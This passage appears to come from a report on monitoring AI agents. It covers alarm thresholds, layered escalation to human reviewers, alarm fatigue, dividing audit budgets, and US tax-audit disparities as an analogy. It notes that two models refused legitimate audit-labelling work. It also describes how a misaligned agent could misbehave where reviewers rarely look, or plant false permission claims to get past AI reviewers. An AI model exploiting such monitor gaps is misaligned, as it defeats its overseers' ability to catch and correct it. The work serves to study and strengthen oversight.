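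The exact wording of the rule also matters when scores tie. Suppose that among 100 honest cases, three score 10, nine score 9, and the rest score lower. If the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, it is 9. Flagging scores of 9 or more would then catch 12% of the honest cases, while flagging only scores above 9 would catch 3%. The rules used by Gao and by Huang and colleagues don't flag cases that tie with the calibration score that sets the threshold. This keeps false alarms within the limit but can reduce detection.

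Interpolating between the available thresholds can produce badly wrong error rates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 classifiers whose published rates came from linear interpolation. Counting the flagged cases directly changed the false positive rate for 19 of them. For one classifier, the published rate was 50%, but the direct count was 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

A finer score may already be available inside the model. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring text as safe or unsafe with QwQ-32B, an open model. In the first, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In the second, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe" as its answer. The table shows the average detection rate across nine datasets at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

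| Score | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |
| Probability of the answer | 30.6% | 16.8% |

Without reasoning, the stated scores detected nothing at this limit on five of the nine datasets. On one of those five, the answer probabilities detected 94.9%. The two scores ranked cases similarly, so Chegini and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the model using too few distinct confidence levels.

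Letting the model reason before it answered usually improved accuracy but reduced detection at the 1% limit. Reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1, even for wrong answers. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Honest cases with such extreme scores are hard to separate from real misbehaviour, however finely the developer adjusts the threshold. In a separate test on detecting unsupported answers, averaging the scores with and without reasoning usually matched or beat the better of the two.

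Asking for a longer scale may not help, since the stated confidence already ran from 0 to 100. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that moving from 9 to 99 levels greatly reduced ties between answers for most scoring methods, but not when the judge used only its most likely score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, works better. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the average is 7.4, while the most likely score is 7. The study compared pairs of answers, so its results may not fully apply to monitors of agents.

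Coarse labels can also hide unequal thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that risk categories can look calibrated in two groups even though each group has a different cut-off. Suppose a monitor labels cases "low", "medium" or "high" and sends the "high" ones to a reviewer, and 10% of "high" cases are misbehaviour in both coding and security work. The "high" label could still start at a probability of 5% for coding and 2% for security. A security task with a 3% probability of misbehaviour would then be reviewed, while a coding task with the same probability would not. A report that gave only the precision of each label would not reveal this difference.

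## How alarms are escalated to human reviewers

The first monitor's threshold determines which cases set off an alarm, but people see only the alarms that later reviewers pass on. Most of those reviewers are also AI systems, and their error rates can differ between groups as much as the first monitor's.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI divides its internal monitoring into four automated layers, followed by a human response:

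- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation

OpenAI had outlined the design two months earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The probes run on every token the model produces. They pass possible problems through stages of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

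A false alarm stops at the first layer that has the relevant information and interprets it correctly. In the login example, a probe might flag the agent for opening the file of stored passwords. A model-based reviewer could read the messages around that step and see that the test needs a password. If the messages were inconclusive, an investigative agent could check whether the file belonged to the test.

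In the spring, OpenAI instead monitored coding agents with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model at maximum reasoning effort, as Ellis (2026) describes in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. Probes need less computing power, so they can cover more traffic, though OpenAI estimates that monitoring still takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If reviewing a transcript took as much computing power as producing it, that would be enough to review one transcript in five. Reviewing a kind of work that the probes often flag would use up much of that capacity.

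When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. For the stronger Astra model, the requirement covered all use with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a parallel system monitors customers' use of Astra with tools.

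The August announcement gives no false positive rate or detection rate for any layer. To compare layers' performance across languages or kinds of task, outsiders would need to know what share of honest cases and what share of staged attacks each layer passes on in each group.

Anthropic's published figures are also only totals. They imply that a person reviews about one in 2,000 flags, or one in every one to two million transcripts. OpenAI's earlier figures imply that the share of its coding transcripts sent for further review was at least ten times Anthropic's share of all transcripts. The two companies may count different things, and neither company's totals would show whether the filters discard nearly all the alarms from a particular group.

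### What layers do to uneven errors

Suppose two layers check the same honest cases from one group, and an alarm continues only if both flag it. If their false positive rates are f₁ and f₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of honest cases that gets through is:

f₁ × f₂ + r × √( f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂) )

Suppose each of two layers flags 10% of honest cases, and a case reaches human reviewers only if both layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0 and 1% of honest cases reach reviewers. That share rises to 5.5% when r is 0.5, and to 10% when r is 1, because both layers then flag exactly the same cases and the second removes no false alarms.

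The same formula applies to detection. If each layer detects 80% of misbehaviour, the share that both detect is 64% when their errors are independent, 72% when r is 0.5, and 80% when they miss the same cases. A second layer that removes many false alarms therefore tends to remove real ones too.

The next table applies this to the earlier example of 9,000 coding and 1,000 security transcripts a day, with ten cases of misbehaviour in total. Both layers have a false positive rate of 0.5% in coding and 10% in security work, and a detection rate of 80% in both.

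| | One layer | Two layers, independent errors | Two layers, correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms a day, coding | 45 | 0.2 | 23 |
| False alarms a day, security | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| True alarms a day | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Share of false alarms from security | 69% | 98% | 71% |
| Precision | 5% | 39% | 8% |

If the two layers make independent errors, the second cuts false alarms from 145 a day to about 10, but it makes the false positive rates more uneven. The rate for security work was 20 times the rate for coding after one layer, and it is 400 times after two, because each layer multiplies the ratio by 20. About 96% of the remaining coding alarms are real, compared with 6% of the security alarms. A reviewer would have even more reason than before to trust coding alarms and doubt security alarms.

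The correlation between the two layers' errors probably also differs between groups. False alarms in ordinary coding may come from quirks of a particular monitor, which another monitor is unlikely to share. In security work, the same password guessing and attack code may trigger false alarms in both layers. If errors were independent in coding but had a correlation of 0.5 in security work, nearly all the remaining false alarms, about 55 a day, would be in security.

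A company can easily measure how often the second layer repeats the first layer's false alarms by running it on honest cases that the first layer has already flagged. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second layer flags 10% of all honest security tasks but 55% of those that the first layer flagged. The 55% is the rate that matters in use, because the second layer only receives tasks that the first layer flagged. A company that tested each layer separately on ordinary honest work would find a false positive rate of 10% for both, and might wrongly expect the two together to flag only 1%.

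Each layer of review loses some real detections, and four layers that each keep 90% of the misbehaviour they receive will together lose 34% of it. No later layer can recover a case that the probes miss, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low and leave most of the sorting to later layers, which have more context. Those layers need to be tested on staged attacks, especially from the groups that produce many false alarms. An investigator that learned to close every alarm about penetration testing would improve precision, but it would also close the alarm about an agent that had moved from the test server to the payroll system.

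### Why later layers repeat earlier mistakes

Using a different model does not always make errors independent. The seven AI-text detectors, for example, all flagged the same 18 honest essays. Two models may have learned from similar labels. If both read only the transcript, they may also lack the same fact, such as a manager's approval by telephone.

A reviewing model can also adopt the agent's view of the case. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR delegated much of the reading to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR warned in its report that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the reviewing models, often accepted the agent's interpretation of events without questioning it.

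An AI reviewer that believes whatever an agent writes would look like an improvement to an alarm system for a while. Suppose an agent writes that the owner of a server has approved its attack. The reviewer will close the alarm, and will be right whenever the agent is honest, which is nearly always. Its false positive rate in security work would be excellent. But it would also close the alarm when the claim was false, and only staged attacks with false explanations would show this. A person who reads the AI's summary instead of the transcript would have the same problem.

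Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 to audit agents' transcripts, but both models refused to label them. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked. A protocol with several layers of review needs a rule, set in advance, for handling refusals. If a refusal counts as an alarm, the group whose transcripts trigger refusals gets more false alarms. If it counts as a pass, that group gets less oversight. Sending the case to another model avoids both problems unless that model also refuses.

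A later layer is less likely to repeat an earlier layer's mistakes if it checks new evidence than if it only reassesses the same evidence. It could look up the agent's assignment, the list of servers the agent may attack, or the support ticket behind a deletion. Checking such records is also the best use of an expensive investigator in a group with many false alarms, because it can clear those alarms without raising the alarm threshold. Someone has to keep the records accurate and prevent the agent from changing them.

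### Rare targets and alarm fatigue

Layers of monitoring are supposed to leave human reviewers with a short list of alarms worth reading. Hall and Thompson found that AI auditors could catch nearly all the reward hacking in METR's labelled transcripts at a false positive rate of 5%, but that catching more misbehaviour meant sorting through more false alarms. They concluded that the auditors were useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when catching nearly every case is very important. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

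If about one transcript in 30 contained misbehaviour, an auditor that caught 98% of cases and flagged 5% of honest work would have a precision of 40%, which most overseers would be glad to have. If only one in 1,000 did, the same auditor would raise about 51 false alarms for every real catch.

Long runs of false alarms make people respond more slowly, an effect known as alarm fatigue. The best measurements come from hospitals. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had met more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay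 may have had other causes, such as nurses recognizing harmless alarms because they knew their patients.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

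Experts also miss more targets in real work when the targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

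Reviewers see only the alarms, so the monitor's precision determines how rare real misbehaviour is among the cases they review. In the example with one layer, 14% of coding alarms are real, compared with only 0.8% of security alarms. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss about 15% of the real coding alarms and about 30% of the real security alarms. The monitor detects 80% of misbehaviour in both groups, so after human review the company would catch roughly 68% in coding and 56% in security work. The high false positive rate in security work would therefore lower detection there. Reading a transcript is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

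Giving a group with a high false positive rate its own queue keeps its alarms from delaying the others, but the reviewers of that queue will hardly ever see a real case. Mixing the queues doesn't solve this, because reviewers can tell a security alarm from a coding alarm and will soon learn which kind is usually false.

A more promising remedy is to make real-looking cases less rare. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), a later paper from the same laboratory, traced the effect to people demanding stronger evidence before they reported a target, though they could still tell targets from other objects as well as before. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

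A company could mix staged attacks into the alarms its reviewers see. For a reviewer who handles 20 security alarms a day, adding two staged attacks a day would raise the share of cases worth reporting from under 1% to about 10%. At ten minutes a case, this would add 20 minutes of work a day, and it would also measure the reviewer's miss rate. The company should tell the reviewer soon after each decision whether the case was staged, before a staged attack triggers a real response.

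### Reviewers who can't judge the case

Practice doesn't help a reviewer who can't understand the transcript. A general engineer may not know whether a command is a normal part of a penetration test, and a reviewer who doesn't read Korean has to trust a translation. If the model that misread the user's permission also translates the transcript, the translation will repeat the mistake in fluent English.

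People find some AI work hard to judge even with plenty of time. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 human audits with an AUROC of 0.59 and a detection rate of 51% at a false positive rate of 31%. The auditors fully identified 17% of the sabotage mechanisms.

OpenAI's rule for its most urgent alerts makes expertise especially important, because the team has to pause the work unless it can show that the flag is false. The rule is sensible for possible breaches of a critical boundary, but it means that the groups reviewers understand least will have the most pauses, even if alarms are spread evenly.

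Suppose a company applied the rule to every alarm in the one-layer example. If its reviewers could clear 95% of the false coding alarms within 30 minutes but only 60% of the false security alarms, they would pause about two honest coding tasks and 40 honest security tasks each day. An honest security task would be 20 times as likely as an honest coding task to set off an alarm, but 160 times as likely to be paused.

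If security specialists took over those alarms and cleared 90% of them in time, the pauses in security would fall from 40 a day to 10. The threshold would stay the same, so the monitor would catch just as much misbehaviour. Few changes to a monitor help this much with so little downside, which is a reason to match reviewers to groups before adjusting thresholds. For rare languages, a company may have only one or two suitable reviewers, and an alarm then has to wait until one of them is awake.

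The person who assigned a task often knows the most about it. In *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI asks developers to show the available information about a stopped task to the user or operator responsible, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. That person usually reads the language of the task and knows what the agent was allowed to do. But their work is on hold until the alert is resolved, which gives them a reason to decide that nothing is wrong. They may also have little to go on, since the alert gives at most a category of concern and sometimes no reason.

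### Log, ask, pause or stop

The burden of a false alarm depends on the response to it. Under the rule described earlier, a less burdensome response is justified at a much lower probability of misbehaviour than a more burdensome one.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Protection if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the case for later review | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | None until somebody reads it |
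| Ask the user | A minute or two, or hours if the user is away | Prevents the action if the user spots the problem |
| Continue with a weaker model | Slower or poorer work | Limits the harm the agent can do |
| Pause the agent | Work waits for a reviewer | Prevents further harm, and the work can resume |
| Stop the agent | Work so far may be lost | Prevents further harm |

In the one-layer example, pausing for half an hour at each of the 100 false security alarms would take up 50 hours of engineers' time a day. Answering a one-minute question at each alarm instead would take less than two hours. But users get tired of alarms too, and someone who approves six harmless commands every morning will probably approve the seventh without reading it. Questions therefore work best when they are few and specific, such as whether the agent may copy a particular file to a particular address.

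The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, which causes friction for honest users. As a compromise, OpenAI lets users easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, both in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex. A false alarm then lowers the quality of the help they get instead of stopping the task. This works better for debugging than for advanced security research, which the weaker model may not be able to do.

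For long tasks, stopping loses more work than any other response. OpenAI tells developers that there is no general way to resume a conversation that its misalignment monitoring has stopped. In the earlier example with tasks of 5 and 50 steps, the monitor flagged about 2.8% of honest short tasks and 25% of honest long ones. If every false alarm stopped the task and the agent had to start again, the average long task would lose about 70 times as many steps as the average short one, despite being only ten times as long.

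The same alarm can also have different consequences for different customers. In OpenAI's Responses API, the system can stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves its context in one of three ways that let the system recognise a continuation. Other requests get alerts but no automatic stop, and this monitoring doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface. A company that compared only the number of alarms in two groups of customers could miss that one group lost work while the other only received alerts.

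Stopping also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a concern. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

For groups with many false alarms, how to escalate an alarm depends mainly on whether the agent's actions can be undone. If they can, as when an agent edits a copy of some code, it is usually enough to log the alarm and review it the same day. A misaligned agent could do some damage before the review, but the company could discard the copy.

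Monitors raise many false alarms during security work on live systems, where mistakes can have serious consequences, so only logging the alarms is too weak and stopping the agent at every one is too disruptive. It is better to let the agent continue with harmless steps while a specialist reviews the proposed action that raised the alarm. The protocol can also require approval for a short list of actions, such as deleting a database or sending files outside the company, whatever score the monitor gives them. Those actions then remain protected even if the security team raises the alarm threshold to reduce false positives.

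## Dividing a limited audit budget

Even with several automated layers, a company may have more alarms than its reviewers can read, and must then choose which ones to review. A poor choice can make uneven false alarms more harmful or create a new unevenness in who gets scrutinized.

### Ranking alarms by the harm a review prevents

For each alarm i, let qᵢ be the probability that it is misbehaviour, Hᵢ the harm a review would prevent if it is, and tᵢ the minutes the review takes. Let xᵢ be 1 if the company reviews the alarm and 0 if it doesn't. With T minutes available, the problem is to choose the x values that

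maximise Σ xᵢ × qᵢ × Hᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ × tᵢ ≤ T

The solution is to work down a list sorted by the expected harm prevented per minute:

vᵢ = qᵢ × Hᵢ / tᵢ

Suppose a plan spends ten minutes on an alarm where each minute of review prevents 2 units of harm, and skips one where each minute would prevent 3. Moving those ten minutes to the skipped alarm prevents 10 more units. Such swaps help until every reviewed alarm has a v at least as high as that of every skipped one. If reviews differ in length, a few minutes may be left over and another combination might use the time slightly better, but the difference is small with dozens of short reviews a day.

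An alarm can deserve an early review even if it is probably false. A coding alarm with a 14% chance of being real, 100 units of harm at stake and a ten-minute review represents 1.4 units of expected harm per minute of review. A payment-system alarm with a 2% chance, 2,000 units and a 20-minute review represents 2 units per minute, so it goes first.

H covers only the harm that a review can still prevent. If the agent has already sent a file to an outsider, the reviewer can stop only what the agent does next. H should also be lower for cases that reviewers often misjudge, since a review prevents no harm if the reviewer wrongly dismisses the alarm.

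Sorting alarms by the monitor's raw score, which many companies would find easier, works only if a given score implies the same chance of misbehaviour in every group. In the earlier example with bell curves, where the monitor is weaker in group B and one case in 1,000 is misbehaviour, a score of 3 in group A means an 8% chance of misbehaviour, while a score of 3.5 in group B means a 2% chance. Sorting by score would put the case from B first, although it would need a score of 4.25 to be as suspicious as the case from A. Sorting by raw score therefore tends to direct reviewers to the group where honest work scores highest, where they will find the most false alarms.

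If a company can't convert scores to probabilities, it can use each group's past precision as q for all of that group's alarms. This ignores differences within a group but removes the worst distortion between groups.

### Sixty reviews for 153 alarms

In the earlier example of coding and security work, the monitor raises about 52 coding alarms a day, of which 7.2 are real, and about 101 security alarms, of which 0.8 are real. Suppose the company can review 60 alarms a day, at ten minutes each, and its reviewers recognise every real case they read. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm from one real coding case.

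| Order of review | Real coding cases found | Real security cases found | Harm prevented if both kinds are equally bad | Harm prevented if a security case is 50 times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.8 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.5 |
| Coding first | 7.2 | 0.06 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Security first | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 23.8 |

Reviewing coding alarms first finds more than twice as many cases as reviewing at random in the same amount of time. A coding alarm is about 17 times as likely to be real as a security alarm (13.8% against 0.8%), so security alarms should come first if a missed security case does more than about 17 times the harm of a missed coding case. If a security review took 30 minutes instead of ten, that threshold would rise to about 52 times.

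The rule switches abruptly from one group to the other at the break-even point, but that point is calculated from rough estimates. If the company had found four real cases in 500 past security alarms, the 95% interval for the precision would run from 0.3% to 2.0%. The break-even point could then be anywhere from 7 to 44 times the harm, even if the precision for coding were known exactly. Estimates of harm are usually even rougher. However, all three orders prevent the same harm at the break-even point and nearly the same harm close to it, so a company that is unsure can split its reviews between the groups and still prevent almost as much harm as with the best order.

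Splitting the budget also keeps the estimates up to date. If reviewers read coding alarms first, they still get to about eight security alarms a day and find a real one roughly every 16 days. If they read security alarms first, they never get to the coding alarms, so the company would not notice if those became more or less reliable.

### When an agent can choose where to misbehave

The calculation above treats the base rate in each group as fixed, but a misaligned agent that could work out which groups reviewers skip would have a reason to misbehave in them. Training could produce the same pattern without any planning by the agent. If developers correct only what reviewers find, misbehaviour will persist in the groups they skip.

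Economists and computer scientists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources decides what to check and the inspected party decides whether and where to break the rules. In *Audit Games* (2013), a defender can audit one of several targets, and the basic model is identical to a simple security patrol game. A guard who walks the same route every night protects the buildings on it, but a burglar can learn that the others are safe to rob. A guard who varies the route at random can give every building some chance of a visit and visit the valuable ones more often.

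The same reasoning applies to the 60 reviews. Suppose an agent gains 1 from misbehaviour in coding and 2 from misbehaviour in security work, and pays a penalty of 4 if a reviewer catches it, for example because the company retrains it or withdraws its access. The monitor flags 80% of misbehaviour in both groups. If g is the gain and reviewers read a randomly chosen share a of a group's alarms, the agent's expected payoff from misbehaving there is:

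payoff = g − 0.8 × a × 4 = g − 3.2 × a

A balanced plan makes this payoff equal in both groups while using all 60 reviews.

| Plan | Coding alarms reviewed | Security alarms reviewed | Agent's payoff in coding | Agent's payoff in security work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding first | 100% | 8% | −2.20 | 1.75 |
| Security first | 0% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Random | 39% | 39% | −0.25 | 0.75 |
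| Balanced | 19% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Reviewing coding alarms first was the best order when base rates were fixed and harms were equal, but it now gives the agent its best opportunity to misbehave, and the balanced plan gives it the worst. With about 80 reviews a day, the company could read 31% of coding alarms and 63% of security alarms, and the agent would no longer gain from misbehaving in either group.

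In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. If the company loses whatever the agent gains, the agent would choose security work about two times in three, because security work has about twice as many false alarms among which the agent can hide a real one. An extra review would then be equally valuable in both groups. The ranking rule still holds, but its probabilities now depend on how the company divides its reviews.

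Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive a similar formula for people who might make false claims for a benefit. To leave a false claim worth u, the auditor should check it with probability:

audit probability = (payment − u) / penalty

The model assumes that people who are indifferent between several false claims will choose the one that is worst for the auditor. The solution therefore makes one false claim very slightly more attractive than the others. For a company, the more attractive option should be the group where misbehaviour does the least harm.

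The formula can give a group no audits. In the example, a company with fewer than about 32 reviews a day would use them all on security work, since an agent would still gain more from misbehaving there than from misbehaving unaudited in coding. Following the formula that far would be unwise, because nobody knows an agent's true gains, and a company that never reviews a group gets no evidence that it guessed them wrong.

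*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared audit policies using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The center's staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. The study used seven types of alert, such as one for an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname. In its simulations, employees knew the audit policy and chose whose record to misuse.

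Yan and colleagues' method caps the number of reviews for each type of alert and randomizes the order of the types. With a budget of 90 reviews, less than a quarter of the average daily alerts in the study, it deterred every simulated attacker. A policy that always began with the most damaging type of violation tended to perform very poorly, because attackers could predict which alerts would go unread. The team chose the attackers' gains and penalties, so the figure of 90 would not carry over to a real hospital, but the weakness of a fixed order probably applies more generally.

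Reviews are also less interchangeable than in these examples. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models inspectors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. A company with few reviewers who can read a rare language is limited in the same way, however it divides the rest of its budget.

### Uneven scrutiny in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it in its automated selection of returns for audit. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The study covered about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, and estimated race from names and neighbourhoods.

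Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and moderate-income workers. Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants at every level of underpaid tax, including among people who had underpaid nothing. The system therefore had uneven false positive rates as well as uneven audit rates.

Researchers can't explain such a gap from ordinary audit records, because those show errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to audit. Elzayn and colleagues instead used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS carries out for research. They simulated different selection rules on these returns, each selecting the same share of claimants for audit, about 1.45%.

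| How the rule selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depended on what the rule was designed to find. The IRS's main system for selecting EITC returns to audit targeted credits claimed in error. These errors, which often involve children who don't meet the legal conditions, were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who had hidden business income, a group that was disproportionately non-Black.

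Prediction errors added to the gap. With a perfect detector of overclaimed credits, the IRS would still have audited Black claimants more often, but the difference would have been 1.1 percentage points instead of about 2. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS used to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns. Missing information raised suspicion, much as a missing record of permission can in a penetration test.

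The credit-focused rule was attractive because its audits were cheaper. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Returns selected for their predicted total underpayment had underpaid by $10,164 on average, compared with $5,952 for those selected for predicted credit overclaims. That difference is far larger than the extra cost of an audit, so an agency that could hire more auditors would gain by switching. With a fixed budget, the case for switching is less clear, because on these averages the cheaper audits find more underpayment per dollar spent. A good rule could still select the business returns whose audits justify their cost, and Elzayn and colleagues found that the overall pattern changed little when they took costs into account.

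A company could repeat the IRS's mistake if it ranked alarms by the chance of confirming any violation. Minor violations are quick to confirm, so reviewers would have a high success rate but would spend most of their time on the groups where minor violations are common. The company can guard against this by including harm in the ranking.

The definition of a successful audit can also distort later selection. The IRS judges its automated selection of EITC returns mainly by the share of audits that end with no change to the tax due, which it tries to keep low. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, points out that the IRS counts an audit as having found something if the taxpayer never replied. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, and the agency uses past results to plan new audits. It could therefore keep selecting people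 who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. A monitoring team would create the same loop if it recorded an alarm as real whenever reviewers couldn't clear it within 30 minutes. Groups that reviewers understand poorly would then appear to misbehave more than others.

### What the IRS changed

IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had broadly confirmed them. It had already changed how it selected EITC cases, and early tests suggested the changes would reduce the disparity and raise the return on each audit.

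The largest measurable change was in the number of audits. The IRS division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%, while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), gives these figures. Halving all EITC audits would also halve the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited unless the IRS also used a better selection rule.

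The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine learning models, one aimed at business expenses. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results to report, and TIGTA criticised it for not setting measurable goals for reducing the disparity. GAO had made six recommendations, including one to calculate success rates without the unanswered audits. The IRS agreed to all six, but all were open as of GAO's latest updates, from January 2025.

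More audits of complex returns also require experienced staff. According to GAO, the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its mission-critical tax examiners and revenue officers to workforce cuts by May 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits fall overwhelmingly on those two groups and that middle-income earners are the least likely to be audited. It is therefore clear that the IRS audited fewer EITC claimants after the study, but unclear whether it selected them more fairly.

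### Queues, quotas, random audits and better monitors

A single shared queue, sorted by expected harm prevented per minute of review, makes the best use of reviewers' time when the company has reliable probabilities for each group, at least a rough idea of the relative harms, and good reason to think that agents won't adapt to the order of review. It suits accidental problems, such as agents carelessly deleting the wrong files. If the probabilities are wrong for one group, reviewers will either spend too much time on that group's alarms or never reach them.

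Quotas reserve a number of reviews for each group. They are most useful when an agent might seek out groups that get little review, when estimates for some groups are poor, or when groups need different reviewers. They can also reduce the number of real cases found. If the company in the example gave 30 reviews to each group, it would find 4.4 real cases a day instead of 7.3. A small minimum reduces the number much less than an equal split does, and unused reviews can go back to the shared queue. A cap on each group, like the ones Yan and colleagues used, stops a burst of false alarms in one group from taking every review.

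Quotas also go out of date. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes how the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from some streams of work. Many EITC claimants file early, and those who file late differ fundamentally from them, so a fixed number could include unproductive cases. The IRS now selects cases from that stream dynamically. A company with quotas should revise them when the mix of work or the agent model changes.

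Random auditing is the only one of these designs that can find misbehaviour the monitor never flags. It also shows whether the ranking picks the right cases for review. Only about 2% of the audited tax returns for 2014 came from the IRS's random research programme, but Elzayn and colleagues could not have simulated the alternative rules without such audits.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of audit selection done with the IRS, found that even a little random exploration greatly reduced bias in estimates of how much tax people underpay. It also warns that unnecessary exploration burdens honest taxpayers. Audits of AI agents are less of a burden, because a reviewer can read a finished transcript without interrupting anybody, whereas the IRS typically freezes a taxpayer's refund during an audit.

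In the example, reserving six of the 60 reviews for random audits of unflagged transcripts would mean giving up only one real case in about 21 days, because under the coding-first order those six reviews would otherwise go to security alarms. In a month of working days, the company would read about 125 unflagged transcripts. This is far too few to measure a miss rate of one in several thousand, but the audits would very probably reveal misbehaviour that had spread to 2.5% of unflagged work. A larger share makes sense when the monitor is new or the agent model has changed. The company can divide these audits by Neyman allocation, with a minimum for each group.

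These designs work well together. The company could reserve ten reviews for randomly chosen security alarms and six for random audits of unflagged work, and give the other 44 to coding alarms. It would find about 6.1 real cases a day among the alarms, compared with 7.3 under the strict coding-first order, but would gain some protection against an agent that adapts and a monitor that fails. Whether that protection justifies missing about one more case a day depends on how seriously the company takes the risk of a misaligned agent.

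Spending on a better monitor competes with spending on more reviewers. Suppose a new monitor for security work cut the false positive rate there from 10% to 2% and still detected 80% of misbehaviour. Security alarms would fall from 101 to 21 a day. If a security case did 50 times the harm of a coding case, reviewing 60 alarms, security first, would prevent about 45 units of harm a day, up from 24 with the old monitor. Keeping the old monitor and doubling the reviews to 120 would prevent about 43 units and take ten more hours of reviewers' time a day. If both kinds of case did the same harm, then with coding alarms reviewed first, the new monitor would raise the number of cases found only from 7.3 to 7.5, because reviewers were already skipping most security alarms.

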